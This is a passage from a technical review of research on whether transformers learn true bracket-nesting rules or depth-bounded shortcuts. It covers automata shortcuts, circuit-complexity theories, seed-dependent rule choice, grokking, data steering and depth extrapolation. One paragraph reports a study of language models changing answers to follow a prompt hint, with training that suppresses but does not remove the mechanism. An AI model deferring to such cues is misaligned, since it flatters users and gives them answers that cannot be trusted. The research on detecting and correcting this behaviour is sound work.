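because each of up to D open brackets can be any of k types. With 8 types and depth 10, that is about 30 binary digits. The two-layer transformer needs memory proportional only to log k at each position, since it can attend to the earlier brackets instead of carrying them along. In return, it needs more precise numbers, and its running time usually grows with the square of the string's length, while a recurrent network's grows in proportion to the length.

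Yao and colleagues found the same advantage in trained networks. They used strings with 8 bracket types and depth up to 10, training on lengths up to 700 and testing on lengths 701 to 1,400. A two-layer transformer exceeded 95% accuracy on closing brackets with a memory of 30 numbers per layer, while an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, needed 50. The transformer did this only when it received each bracket's position as a single steadily rising number. With either of the two standard position encodings, it did well up to length 700 but failed on longer strings of the same depth.

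### Shortcuts through many steps

The two-layer network tracks a stack without adding and removing items one by one. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that such shortcuts are common. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule that gives its next state from its current state and the next symbol. For example, the parity automaton tracks whether the number of 1s is odd by switching between two states at every 1. A bracket checker with a depth limit is also an automaton, because a stack with room for D items has finitely many possible contents, but the true counter is not an automaton because its count has no upper limit.

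The obvious way to simulate T steps of an automaton uses T layers, one per step. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a network that gives exactly the same answers with far fewer layers. One method, which works for every automaton, treats each symbol as a table showing where each starting state leads. The first layer merges neighbouring tables into tables for two steps, the next merges those into tables for four steps, and so on. A hundred steps take seven rounds of merging, and the number of layers grows with log T.

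Many automata need even fewer layers. Parity needs only one, in which attention counts the 1s and the rest of the layer works out whether the count is odd. For a large class called solvable automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length, because these automata break down into simple counters and memory cells. For the rest, no fixed number is enough, given reasonable limits on the network's width and precision, unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same.

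One of the automata closely resembles the counter that sticks at 3. It has a row of n places and moves one place left or right at each symbol, staying put if the move would take it past either end. With a small addition to the standard architecture, a two-layer transformer can simulate it for any n and any number of steps. A transformer can therefore represent a cap on counting with few layers.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether transformers learn shortcuts in training. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata, with the correct state given after every symbol. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of new sequences of the same kind right. Training used at most about a million of the at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the transformers could not have memorised the answers. But training was unstable, and some runs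 got worse as they continued.

### Where learned shortcuts break

Liu and colleagues had trained these parity networks on sequences in which each symbol had a 50% chance of being a 1. The networks did much worse when 1s were rarer or more common, and accuracy fell further the more the proportion changed. The researchers suspected that the networks were counting the 1s and then looking up whether the total was odd, which would leave them without an answer for totals that were rare in training. When they sorted the results by the number of 1s, the errors did occur at those totals.

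They also tested parity and brackets on sequences longer than those in training, and the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply. Shifting the position labels at random during training helped but did not fix the problem, and neither did removing the labels. LSTMs stayed at 100% on all these tests. So did transformers trained to write out each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent ones, which made them work step by step.

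The shortcut computes a total, which an automaton that flips between two states never does, and that total determined where the networks failed. A network that has learned brackets could likewise have a limit on some quantity other than depth, such as the number of opening brackets or the distance between a bracket and its match. Someone who varied only the depth could miss that limit, or reach it by accident and mistake it for a limit on depth.

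### Seven theories and four bracket tasks

Computer scientists often study what transformers can do in general by comparing them with circuits. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. TC⁰ also allows gates that check whether a count passes a threshold. Hard-attention transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, and soft-attention transformers with about log n digits of precision, where n is the input length, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Bracket strings of unlimited depth lie outside AC⁰ but inside TC⁰. The circuit bounds are therefore consistent with Hahn's result on hard attention, but do not rule out a soft-attention transformer that handles every depth.

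These results also do not establish that a transformer can represent the nesting rule at every depth, since transformers may be unable to solve every problem in TC⁰. A soft-attention transformer that rounds every operation to a fixed number of digits can compute only functions in AC⁰, so it fails on unlimited nesting, much like the true counter with only two binary digits of storage.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared AC⁰, TC⁰ and five other theories with experiments:

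- Star-free describes hard attention in which each position sees only earlier ones.
- C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs convert directly into soft-attention transformers. Its main operation counts how many earlier positions meet some condition.
- MPC treats positions as computers that exchange limited messages over a fixed number of rounds.
- BAPO asks how much information has to pass from the earlier part of the input to the later part.
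- Sensitivity asks how often changing one input bit changes the answer. It covers only functions of bits, so it makes no prediction about brackets.

For one type of bracket, a C-RASP program can make the same checks as a true counter, so it can be turned into a transformer that works at every depth. No C-RASP program can do the task with two types, where counting is not enough because a string like "([)]" has matching counts of each type but is wrongly nested.

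In the bracket experiments, a network had to list every legal next symbol at each point in a correctly nested string, and its answer counted only if the list was right at every point. In the first of three tests, the researchers trained and tested four-layer transformers on strings with the same number of bracket pairs, up to 256. In the second, they trained on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and tested on up to 256, trying 27 combinations of network size and position encoding with five random seeds each. In the third, they gave the task to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning turned off and at most 128 pairs. A test was passed if at least one network or model got 90% of the strings right at the largest size and, in the second test, at every smaller size as well.

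| Task | Theories predicting "easy" | Theories predicting "hard" | Same length | Longer strings | Pretrained, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type, depth up to 4 | all six | none | pass | fail | fail |
| One type, any depth | TC⁰, C-RASP, MPC | Star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | fail | pass | fail |
| Two types, depth up to 4 | all six | none | pass | fail | fail |
| Two types, any depth | TC⁰, MPC | Star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP, BAPO | fail | fail | fail |

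No theory correctly predicts all of these results. The failures on longer strings of depth up to 4 can't be due to depth, since the test strings stayed within the depth limit used in training. These failures don't necessarily contradict Yao and colleagues, whose transformers handled longer strings, because that test only doubled the length, scored closing brackets one at a time, and used a position encoding that was not among the nine in the later study.

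The pass in the second row looks odd beside the failure to its left, but the same-length test used only one architecture, while the test on longer strings searched through 27. The pass came from one seed of one of these, a network with no position encoding and a special symbol to mark the start of the string. The network may have learned to count brackets as the C-RASP program does, though passing on strings of up to 256 pairs doesn't prove it. It probably handled greater depth as well as greater length, because the researchers drew their strings uniformly from all balanced strings of a given size. By a standard formula, such strings have an average depth of about 9 at 32 pairs and 27 at 256.

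Altabaa and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning, which helped greatly on most of the other tasks. It solved most of the suite up to the largest size but still failed on brackets. They think the answer format is the likely cause. A string of 128 pairs requires 257 separate lists of legal symbols, and one wrong list makes the whole answer wrong. The result is weak evidence about nesting, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. In theory, a transformer that can write enough intermediate steps can carry out any computation, so the single-pass limits don't apply to it.

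### "Hard" predictions and "easy" ones

Across all their tasks, Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of "hard" were much more accurate than predictions of "easy". The same gap appears in the four bracket tasks, where "hard" was right in 18 of 21 cases and "easy" in 15 of 51, counting each theory's prediction once against each of the three outcomes.

Predictions that a task is easy for a transformer often rest on a hand-designed network, such as the one by Yao and colleagues, and training isn't guaranteed to find its weights. Other predictions rest only on an upper bound such as TC⁰, in which case "easy" means only that nobody has ruled the task out.

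Several of the theories predict that transformers will fail at parity because they cannot represent it. The transformers in these experiments did fail, but because they didn't learn parity, not because they couldn't represent it. A transformer can easily represent parity on eight bits, yet with 65,536 training examples of that length, they got no more than 59% of the training examples right. Liu and colleagues did get transformers to learn parity on 100 symbols, and one likely reason is that they labelled the state after every symbol, whereas Altabaa and colleagues labelled only the final answer.

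Suppose a soft-attention transformer with dozens of layers trains on brackets up to depth 3. Its weights could implement the cancelling method with three rounds or the two-layer method with D set to 3. Both fit all the training data and fail at depth 4. If the network has access to the string's length, n, its weights could instead implement the version of the two-layer method that uses n in place of D, which works to whatever depth the precision of its numbers allows. A failure at depth 4 would therefore not be due to a shortage of layers. Because the architecture can represent all three methods, a proof about what it can represent isn't enough to determine whether the network will learn a depth-bounded heuristic. That depends on the network's inductive bias.

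## When several rules fit the training data, which one is learned?

Researchers can observe inductive bias directly by training networks on examples that fit two rules and then testing them where the rules disagree. They need many networks, because the random seed alone can decide which rule a network learns. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings with one type of bracket in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

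### Counting and nesting

Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, c(j) the number of closing ones, and n the string's length. The rule that Li and colleagues call EQUAL-COUNT accepts a string if

o(n) = c(n).

The other rule, NESTED, accepts it if this is true and also

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

Since o(j) − c(j) is the running count of unclosed brackets, EQUAL-COUNT checks only that the count ends at 0, while NESTED also checks that it never falls below 0. NESTED is the correct rule for one type of bracket. The count for "())(" runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so EQUAL-COUNT accepts the string and NESTED rejects it.

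The researchers trained each network for five passes over the same 200,000 distinct strings of 2 to 40 symbols. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The researchers excluded every string with equal counts and wrong nesting from training, and used 1,000 such strings as the out-of-distribution test. All 270 networks classified at least 99% of new strings of the training kind correctly. NESTED rejects every string in the out-of-distribution test, so a network scores 100% if it follows NESTED and 0% if it follows EQUAL-COUNT.

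### What the 270 networks learned

Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They set weight decay to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Weight decay is a common form of regularization that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, so a weight stays large only if training keeps reinforcing it. They trained each combination of these settings from five sets of starting weights and with three orderings of the data.

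When Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers on the test strings, they found a cluster for EQUAL-COUNT, a cluster for NESTED and a small third cluster that they had not planned for. Networks in the third cluster accepted test strings that began with "(" and rejected those that began with ")". Li and colleagues call this heuristic FIRST-SYMBOL. It scores about 55% because about 55% of the test strings begin with ")".

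| Layers | Networks | Accept every test string | Go by the first symbol | Reject at least 90% | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that following a rule is all-or-nothing. That fits the one-layer networks well, since the 11 in the last column come close to EQUAL-COUNT, but it fits the deeper ones less well. About 15 more of the three-layer networks score below 10%, but about 130 of the 180 deeper networks still score between 10% and 90%, and only three of the 270 networks rejected every test string. Many of these networks seem to have learned behaviour that tends towards one rule but has exceptions.

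The number of layers and weight decay mattered most. None of the one-layer networks learned NESTED, plausibly because NESTED requires finding the count at every position and then looking for a negative count, and the obvious way to do that uses one layer for each step. Two-layer networks leaned towards NESTED more than three-layer networks did. Weight decay made networks with the same settings behave more alike, favouring EQUAL-COUNT in networks with one or three layers and NESTED in those with two. The number of heads made no significant difference.

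Chance had a large effect too. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, often moved the test score by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. Li and colleagues also examined 79 language models that were trained to turn English statements into questions and differed essentially only in seed. Those models split into two clusters as well, one for each rule that fitted their training data.

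LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, behaved differently on the same bracket data. Every LSTM scored above 60% on the test strings, so none had learned EQUAL-COUNT. An LSTM computes the running count before reaching the total, which may make a negative count easy to detect. The LSTMs were also larger, with about 250,000 parameters compared with 53,000 to 153,000 for the transformers, so the comparison is not quite even.

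### A leftover check on the first symbol

FIRST-SYMBOL is a poor rule for the training data. Every correct string begins with "(", but so do about half of the faulty ones, so a network that used only this heuristic would get about 75% right. The 18 networks in the third cluster got at least 99% right, so they must have learned something better for strings like those in training, yet judged the other strings by their first symbol.

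Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from an earlier stage of training. On this account, a network first learns to check the first symbol because that is an easy way to beat chance. It later learns to count, and on familiar strings training suppresses the old check without removing it. Two observations support this account. All 18 networks were trained without weight decay, which tends to clear away weights that no longer reduce the error. And many one-layer networks that ended with EQUAL-COUNT had passed through a stage where they scored about 55% on the test strings. Where copies from that stage were saved, they almost always went by the first symbol.

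The old check may not even need suppressing. Consider the rule "accept if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening bracket". It gives the right answer on every training string, because a correct string passes both checks and a faulty one already fails the count. On the test strings the counts are always equal, so only the first symbol is left to decide. This combined rule reproduces everything the 18 networks did:

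| String | Kind | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | Equal counts and "(" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | training | accept | accept | accept |
| ((() | training | reject | reject | reject |
| ))() | training | reject | reject | reject |
|)( | test | accept | reject | accept |
| )()( | test | accept | reject | reject |

Under either description, the check on the first symbol makes no difference to accuracy on the training data once the network can count. A developer watching that accuracy would see a perfect score and could not tell that the check was still there. The check would matter only for strings where counting did not determine the answer.

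Nobody has isolated the circuit behind FIRST-SYMBOL, so the account of how it developed remains a hypothesis. Early shortcuts also do not always last. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), two-layer networks on another task also began with a shortcut, but by the time they generalized, between 96% and 100% of their attention heads met the paper's test for a robust circuit.

Language models provide a partial parallel. Many of them change their answer to a multiple-choice question if the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four training methods that teach a model to answer the same way with and without the hint. All four reduced the hint's effect. The researchers then took the few attention heads known to carry hints to the answer and reset them to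 their values on a prompt with no hint. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining hint-induced errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the old mechanism, but the models still used it. The training prompts had also always placed the hint before the question. When the hint came at the very end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect.

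### Rules that arrive late

The bracket networks that settled on NESTED often did so long after they had mastered the training data. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had already found the same delay in language tasks. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, they call it structural grokking, after "grokking", the term for when a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right.

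One task was to turn statements into questions. For example, "The bird will chase the cats that can swim" becomes "Will the bird chase the cats that can swim?" A linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, produces this question. So does a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The bird that can sing will fly". The hierarchical rule gives "Will the bird that can sing fly?" and the linear one gives "Can the bird that sing will fly?" The training questions included only cases where both rules give the same result.

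Earlier researchers had reported that transformers fail this test, with accuracies below 20%. They had followed the normal practice of stopping training when accuracy on familiar sentences stopped improving. Murty and colleagues continued training to 300,000 steps. Between the usual stopping point and the end, average accuracy on the separating sentences rose from under 40% to nearly 90% for questions, and from under 50% to nearly 80% for a similar task about verb endings. Accuracy on familiar sentences had long been flat, so it did not reflect this improvement.

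They trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten seeds for each. On both language tasks the results formed an inverted U: most seeds succeeded at a middle number of layers, and few or none did at either end. Li and colleagues found the same shape, with the peak at two layers. The best number of layers therefore depends on the task, and a developer could not have predicted it from theory.

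Late improvement is unreliable. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studies the original kind of grokking in a network of about 12,000 parameters and reports how often it happens across ten or more seeds. Three findings from single runs, including that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking, disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs with more seeds. Grokking was also most frequent at intermediate weight decay and less frequent at lower or higher values.

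### Sentences that tip the balance

In the question task, the training questions fit both rules equally well, so something else must determine which one the model learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced much of the effect to a second task in the same training data, in which the model copies a statement. Copying doesn't involve moving an auxiliary, so the copied sentences can take any form without revealing which rule is correct for questions.

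The researchers varied these sentences and trained 50 seeds on each version. Some sentences were centre-embedded, like "The bird that can sing will fly". Others had the extra clause at the end, where a model can usually predict a verb from the noun just before it. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when there were no copied sentences, or only sentences of the second kind. When the copied sentences were all centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Every model scored 100% on familiar questions.

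Mixing the two kinds of examples made training unstable. In many runs, accuracy on the questions that separate the rules swung up and down while accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. The runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100%, and the same mixed data could lead to either, depending on the seed. Qin and colleagues think that competition between the two kinds of examples also explains structural grokking. In their account, a model learns a rule at once when all the data favour it, and a late switch requires examples that favour different rules.

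Qin and colleagues found that the number of different structures among the copied sentences mattered separately from the sentences' complexity. With fewer than 5 structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. Between 5 and 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned a general rule. But when 99% of the copied sentences had the extra clause at the end, adding variety to the remaining 1% led the models to learn the incorrect linear rule.

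The training objective also affects which rule is learned. According to Qin and colleagues, a study by Kabir Ahuja and others found that transformers generalized hierarchically only when they were trained to predict the whole text, as language models are.

### Steering with strings that both rules reject

If the training data can change which rule a network learns, a developer might choose the data to get the rule they want. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this on Li and colleagues' bracket task, using only strings on which EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED agree.

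Their method rests on a measure of how much room a solution has, called the local learning coefficient and written λ. Take all the weight settings near a solution whose error is within some small tolerance of the minimum. Halving the tolerance shrinks the volume of these settings by a factor of about 2^λ. A low λ means that many weights can change without doing harm. For an ideal Bayesian learner with n training examples, if solutions A and B fit equally well, then to a first approximation

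odds of A over B = n^(λ_B − λ_A).

With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ makes the solution with the lower λ 200,000 times as likely. Wang and Murfet assume that ordinary training roughly follows this preference, an assumption with some support but no proof. On the original data, training runs with different random seeds learned different rules, so either the two rules have very close values of λ or training follows the formula only loosely.

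The coefficient depends on the training data, so adding strings can raise it for one rule more than for the other. Wang and Murfet took trained networks at both extremes, estimated how each of 1,024 strings affected their coefficients, and looked at the strings where the effects differed most. They found two recognizable types:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, like "(())))".
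- "Almost equal" strings have counts that differ by two, and the running count spends at least as much time below 0 as above it, as in "))(())".

They generated thousands of new almost-nested and almost-equal strings, swapped each type in for some of the faulty strings in the original data, and trained 100 new networks on each version. On the original data, the networks rejected 31.0% of the test strings on average. With almost-nested strings swapped in, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned EQUAL-COUNT. With almost-equal strings swapped in, it rose to 49.7%.

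Near misses for nesting teach a network to ignore nesting, probably because almost-nested strings are harder to reject than almost-equal ones by checking for a negative running count, but no harder to reject by counting. The counts differ by two in both types of string, but the running count is negative only in the last two symbols of an almost-nested string, while it is negative repeatedly in an almost-equal one. The measurements fit this explanation. Almost-nested strings raised λ for NESTED and barely changed it for EQUAL-COUNT. Wang and Murfet had meant the almost-equal strings to raise λ for EQUAL-COUNT, but these lowered it for both rules, and much more for NESTED.

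The result shows that examples can steer a network between two rules even if no example separates them. But Wang and Murfet knew both rules in advance and picked their extreme networks by scores on the separating strings. Someone who already has such strings could add them to the training data instead. The method would be more useful where a developer can recognize a model with the wrong rule but cannot produce or label the cases that separate that rule from the right one. Wang and Murfet hope to use the method against unwanted goals in AI systems, but they say this has yet to be tested.

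### Simplest for which network?

A common answer is that training prefers the simplest rule, and there is good evidence for some such preference. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on functions that take seven bits and return one. The networks saw the answers for 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit perfectly. A learner that chose among these at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did far better when the true function was simple, meaning that its list of 128 answers compresses well. Even before training, when their weights were random, networks were far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one.

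This preference for simple functions depends on how developers set up the network. When Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, the networks did significantly worse on simple functions. Earlier work traced the preference to ReLU, a standard function that networks apply to each number between layers. Teney, Jiang and colleagues built on that work in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) and found tasks on which other functions work better. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), Teney and colleagues tuned the corresponding functions in transformers for one task at a time, including one with brackets. The tuned networks learned their own tasks much better, but few of the gains carried over to other tasks, on which many did worse than a standard transformer.

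A preference for simple functions may also be too coarse to determine whether a network learns EQUAL-COUNT or NESTED. Both are tiny programs compared with a table of 200,000 memorized answers. EQUAL-COUNT is shorter, since NESTED contains it and adds a second condition, but networks don't always learn the shorter rule. In the study by Li and colleagues, one-layer transformers mostly learned EQUAL-COUNT, two-layer transformers tended to learn NESTED, and no LSTM learned EQUAL-COUNT. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the network's settings.

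More data need not help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as a search for the shortest total description, which consists of the rule plus whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose the correct rule takes d more bits to describe than a shortcut, a share p of the examples separates them, and each of those costs the shortcut b extra bits. With N examples, the correct rule gives the shorter description once

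N × p × b > d.

If 1 example in 10,000 separates the rules, and the shorter rule needs 10 extra bits to encode each such example, a rule that is 100 bits longer is favoured after 100,000 examples. No string in the bracket data separates the rules (p = 0), so on this account the shortcut keeps its advantage however many strings the network is trained on.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to the word "simple" because simplicity depends on the language of the description, as in Goodman's example of "grue" and "bleen". Counting parameters does not avoid the problem. The curves y = sin(ax) have only one parameter, a, yet when used as classifiers they can fit arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points. Theorems in statistics link good prediction to the simplicity of a whole class of models, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of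 none that links it to the simplicity of an individual model. Those theorems also concern new cases of the same kind as the training data, and on such cases EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED are both always right.

The claim that training prefers the simplest rule therefore predicts little until someone specifies the network, its settings and its data. It may then be quicker to train a hundred copies and check which rule each one learns.

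### A wrong rule is not yet a shallow one

Unlike the capped counter, EQUAL-COUNT fails on ")(", where the running count goes from 0 to −1 and back to 0. Its mistakes don't depend on how many brackets are open, so it is not a depth-bounded heuristic for nesting.

Conversely, a network in the NESTED cluster may still have a depth cap. A correct string of 40 symbols cannot be more than 20 deep, and most are far shallower, so a network could reject the few deepest ones and still get 99% right. The separating strings would not reveal the cap either, because the right answer to all of them is "reject", so wrongly rejecting deep strings would not lower the network's score. Murty and colleagues also included a task with 20 types of bracket and tested their networks on arrangements absent from the training data, but they kept both the training and test strings within depth 10. To find a cap, a tester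 needs correct strings deeper than any in the training data.

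## How far past its training depth does a learned rule hold?

Strings deep enough to expose a cap also tend to be longer than those in training. A string of depth 20 has at least 40 symbols, while one of depth 3 may have only six. A network that fails on the deeper string may have lost track of the nesting, or it may never have been trained on a 40th symbol. Liu et al. and Altabaa et al. both found transformers that failed on longer strings with no extra nesting, so a fair test of depth has to hold length constant.

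### Plans of equal length

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with nested plans in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*. An opening bracket starts a subgoal of one of eight types, and a closing bracket ends it. Every plan has 48 subgoals and 194 tokens, whatever its depth. To build a plan of depth d, they nest d subgoals inside one another and attach the other 48 − d at random without going deeper than d. At each closing bracket, the network must output the type of the subgoal that is ending. A plan counts as solved only if all 48 answers are right.

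Zhang and colleagues trained 120 small transformers from scratch. The training plans ranged in depth from 1 to a maximum of 2, 4, 6 or 8. The networks had 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers, and one wide two-layer design had about as many parameters as the 12-layer one. The researchers count a depth as within a network's reach if it solves at least half of the plans at that depth.

| Training depth | Extrapolation depth |
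|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 |
| 6 | 6 to 9 |
| 8 | 9 to 12 |

The table omits six wide two-layer networks because that design did not reliably master its training depths of 2 and 4. In the other networks, the extrapolation depth rose with the training depth and never exceeded it by more than four levels. The number of layers made no systematic difference, which fits poorly with the paper's theory that the number of layers limits the depth a network can resolve in one pass.

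Cancelling brackets from the inside out takes about one layer per level, so a two-layer network that worked this way would fail beyond about depth 2. Yet two-layer networks trained to depth 8 reached depth 9 or beyond. They may have learned something closer to Yao and colleagues' two-layer method, which compares depths and has a maximum depth D built into its weights.

A network at its extrapolation depth still gets most brackets right. If errors were spread evenly over the 48 answers, a network that solved half the plans would name 98.6% of the types correctly. Scoring brackets one at a time would therefore give a deeper limit for the same network.

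Equal length does not make the plans equal in every other way. If a pair of brackets has m pairs inside it, its two ends are 2m + 1 brackets apart. Averaged over all the pairs in a string, this gives

average distance between partners = 2 × (average depth of a pair) − 1.

Partners are therefore further apart on average in deeper plans, so a limit on distance could look like a limit on depth. Shallow plans can also contain a few widely separated partners, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

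### A thousand symbols, but only one level

A transformer can classify very long expressions correctly and still fail on short ones with nested parentheses. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, Wei (2026) trained networks to decide whether an arithmetic expression is legal. The training expressions had at most 12 symbols, with "id" standing for any quantity, as in "id + id × id". A two-layer transformer with about 166,000 parameters scored 100% on flat expressions of 1,000 symbols but 0% on "((id))", which has five symbols and a depth of 2. Length can't explain the failure, since five symbols is well within the training range.

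A small fraction of the training expressions had depth 2 or more, so the network's extrapolation depth was lower than the greatest depth in its data. When deep examples are rare, the greatest depth in the data is a poor guide to what a network will learn. Liu and colleagues' parity networks similarly failed on totals that seldom came up in training.

Wei then trained the same design on data in which about 30% of the expressions had depth 2 to 4. It handled expressions like "(((id)))" up to depth 7, but its accuracy on long expressions fell to 74.5% at 100 symbols and about 75% at 1,000, where guessing would score 50%. A neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update by looking only at their neighbours, showed the same trade-off, so Wei suspects the training procedure more than the architecture. The 12-symbol limit on training expressions may be part of the problem, because an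 expression of depth 5 already needs 11 symbols, so no training example could be both long and deep.

The figure of depth 7 may also overstate how far the rule holds. Any expression of the form "(((id)))" is legal, so a network that had merely become more likely to accept deep strings would pass too. Ruling this out would require testing equally deep strings with a bracket missing.

### Running the same layer again

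*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) studies a depth-recurrent transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly instead of using a fixed stack of layers. The user chooses the number of repetitions, so a harder problem can get more steps without more parameters.

One of Chen's tasks was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "!((T&F)|(!(T|F)))", where "T" and "F" are true and false and the other symbols mean not, and, and or. The network trained on expressions of depth 1 to 8, with 4 to 16 repetitions. Given enough repetitions, it was more than 90% accurate at depth 14. But repetition does not explain this result, because a standard transformer with 6.4 times as many parameters averaged 97% on expressions deeper than those in training, compared with 95% for the recurrent network.

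Repetition mattered more in a task where the network had to determine whether a path led from one point in a graph to another. Chen restricted attention so that each repetition could carry information across only one link. After training on paths of up to 5 links, the recurrent network solved paths of 8 links. A standard transformer's accuracy fell from 77% at 6 links to chance at 8. The recurrent network's accuracy jumped from chance to nearly perfect once the repetitions equalled the number of links. This is how a rule-follower with limited resources should behave, at least up to 8 links. At 10 links, extra repetitions no longer helped, although a wider network could solve those paths.

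Chen also tried a recurrent design that learns when to stop. It ran for about 3 repetitions on paths of one link and only about 4.5 on paths of 8 to 12 links, where its accuracy was at chance. The architecture allowed more repetitions, but the network had learned a stopping rule that suited the short paths it was trained on. A network's depth limit can therefore apply to how many repetitions it runs as well as to what it computes.

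### Short chains that carry over to long ones

The most encouraging result comes from reinforcement learning. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, in any order, and names a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it writes the last point of either chain. The reward depends only on whether that point is the end of the chain it started on, not on whether the model followed the links.

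The paper proves that a simple one-layer transformer nevertheless learns to follow them, provided that some fixed share c of the training examples start within a few links of the end. After a training time that grows no faster than

n² / (c × ε²),

every step goes forward along the chain with probability at least 1 − ε, from any starting point. In the theorem c can be 1, in which case every training example is short. If all the examples instead start far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes until the training time is exponential in n. A model that has not yet learned to follow links will usually jump between chains on a long journey, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. The reward then carries almost no information about whether any single step was a good one.

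The proof assumes a simplified attention mechanism and a model that already has a slight preference for going forward. The experiments used an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. The test problems had a complexity of 15, where complexity measures how much reasoning the answer requires.

| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
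|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

A model trained on problems of difficulty 10 or lower did far better on problems of difficulty 15 than a model trained only on problems of difficulty 15. But training only on very simple problems did not help the model solve harder ones, so the theorem's case of c = 1 is too optimistic for this model.

### Why the limits differ

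| Study | Task | Training depth | Still works at | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | name the type of every closing bracket | 8 | 9 to 12 | none |
| Wei | judge whether an expression is legal | mostly 0 or 1 | 1 | none |
| Wei, with deeper data | the same | 4 | 7 | none |
| Chen | evaluate a Boolean expression | 8 | 14 | repeated layer |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | solve linked equations | 10 | 15 | written out |

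These limits can't be compared directly, because Zhang and colleagues required 48 correct answers per plan, while Chen required one true-or-false answer. A network that correctly evaluated 80% of Chen's expressions and guessed the rest would score 90%.

A network can also sometimes evaluate a Boolean expression correctly without resolving its deepest levels. For example, "T | (...)" is true whatever the parentheses contain. In a nested plan, however, every closing bracket has one particular partner, whose type the network has to identify.

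Letting a model write out its steps changes the task more fundamentally. To follow a chain of links, the model looks up the current point and writes down the next one. This operation is the same size however long the chain is, so each step in a long chain resembles those in training. A network that reads a nested plan in one pass can't write down intermediate steps, so its internal activity has to distinguish every level of nesting.

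### Written steps have a limit too

Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, tested written steps on brackets directly. Their networks have about a million parameters and read strings of 32 bracket pairs, so length is again constant. The networks must output the opening brackets on the way to the most deeply nested pair. Some learned to answer at once, while others learned to copy out the string repeatedly, each time deleting a pair that could not be part of the answer, until only the path to the deepest pair was left. Valle and Reid left some depths out of training and tested the networks on those.

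| Depths left out of training | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80.5% | 98.0% |
| Deepest | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Shallowest | 39.6% | 21.6% |

Written steps almost closed the gap when the new depths lay between trained ones, but helped much less beyond the deepest trained depth. They made performance worse on the shallowest strings. A shallow string of 32 pairs has a short path and many pairs to delete, so it needs more written steps than the training examples did. Written steps therefore replaced part of the networks' limit on depth with a limit on the number of steps.

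The content of the steps mattered, not just the extra computation they allowed. When Valle and Reid replaced the steps in training with rows of dots, accuracy on the deepest strings fell to zero.

### One level per call

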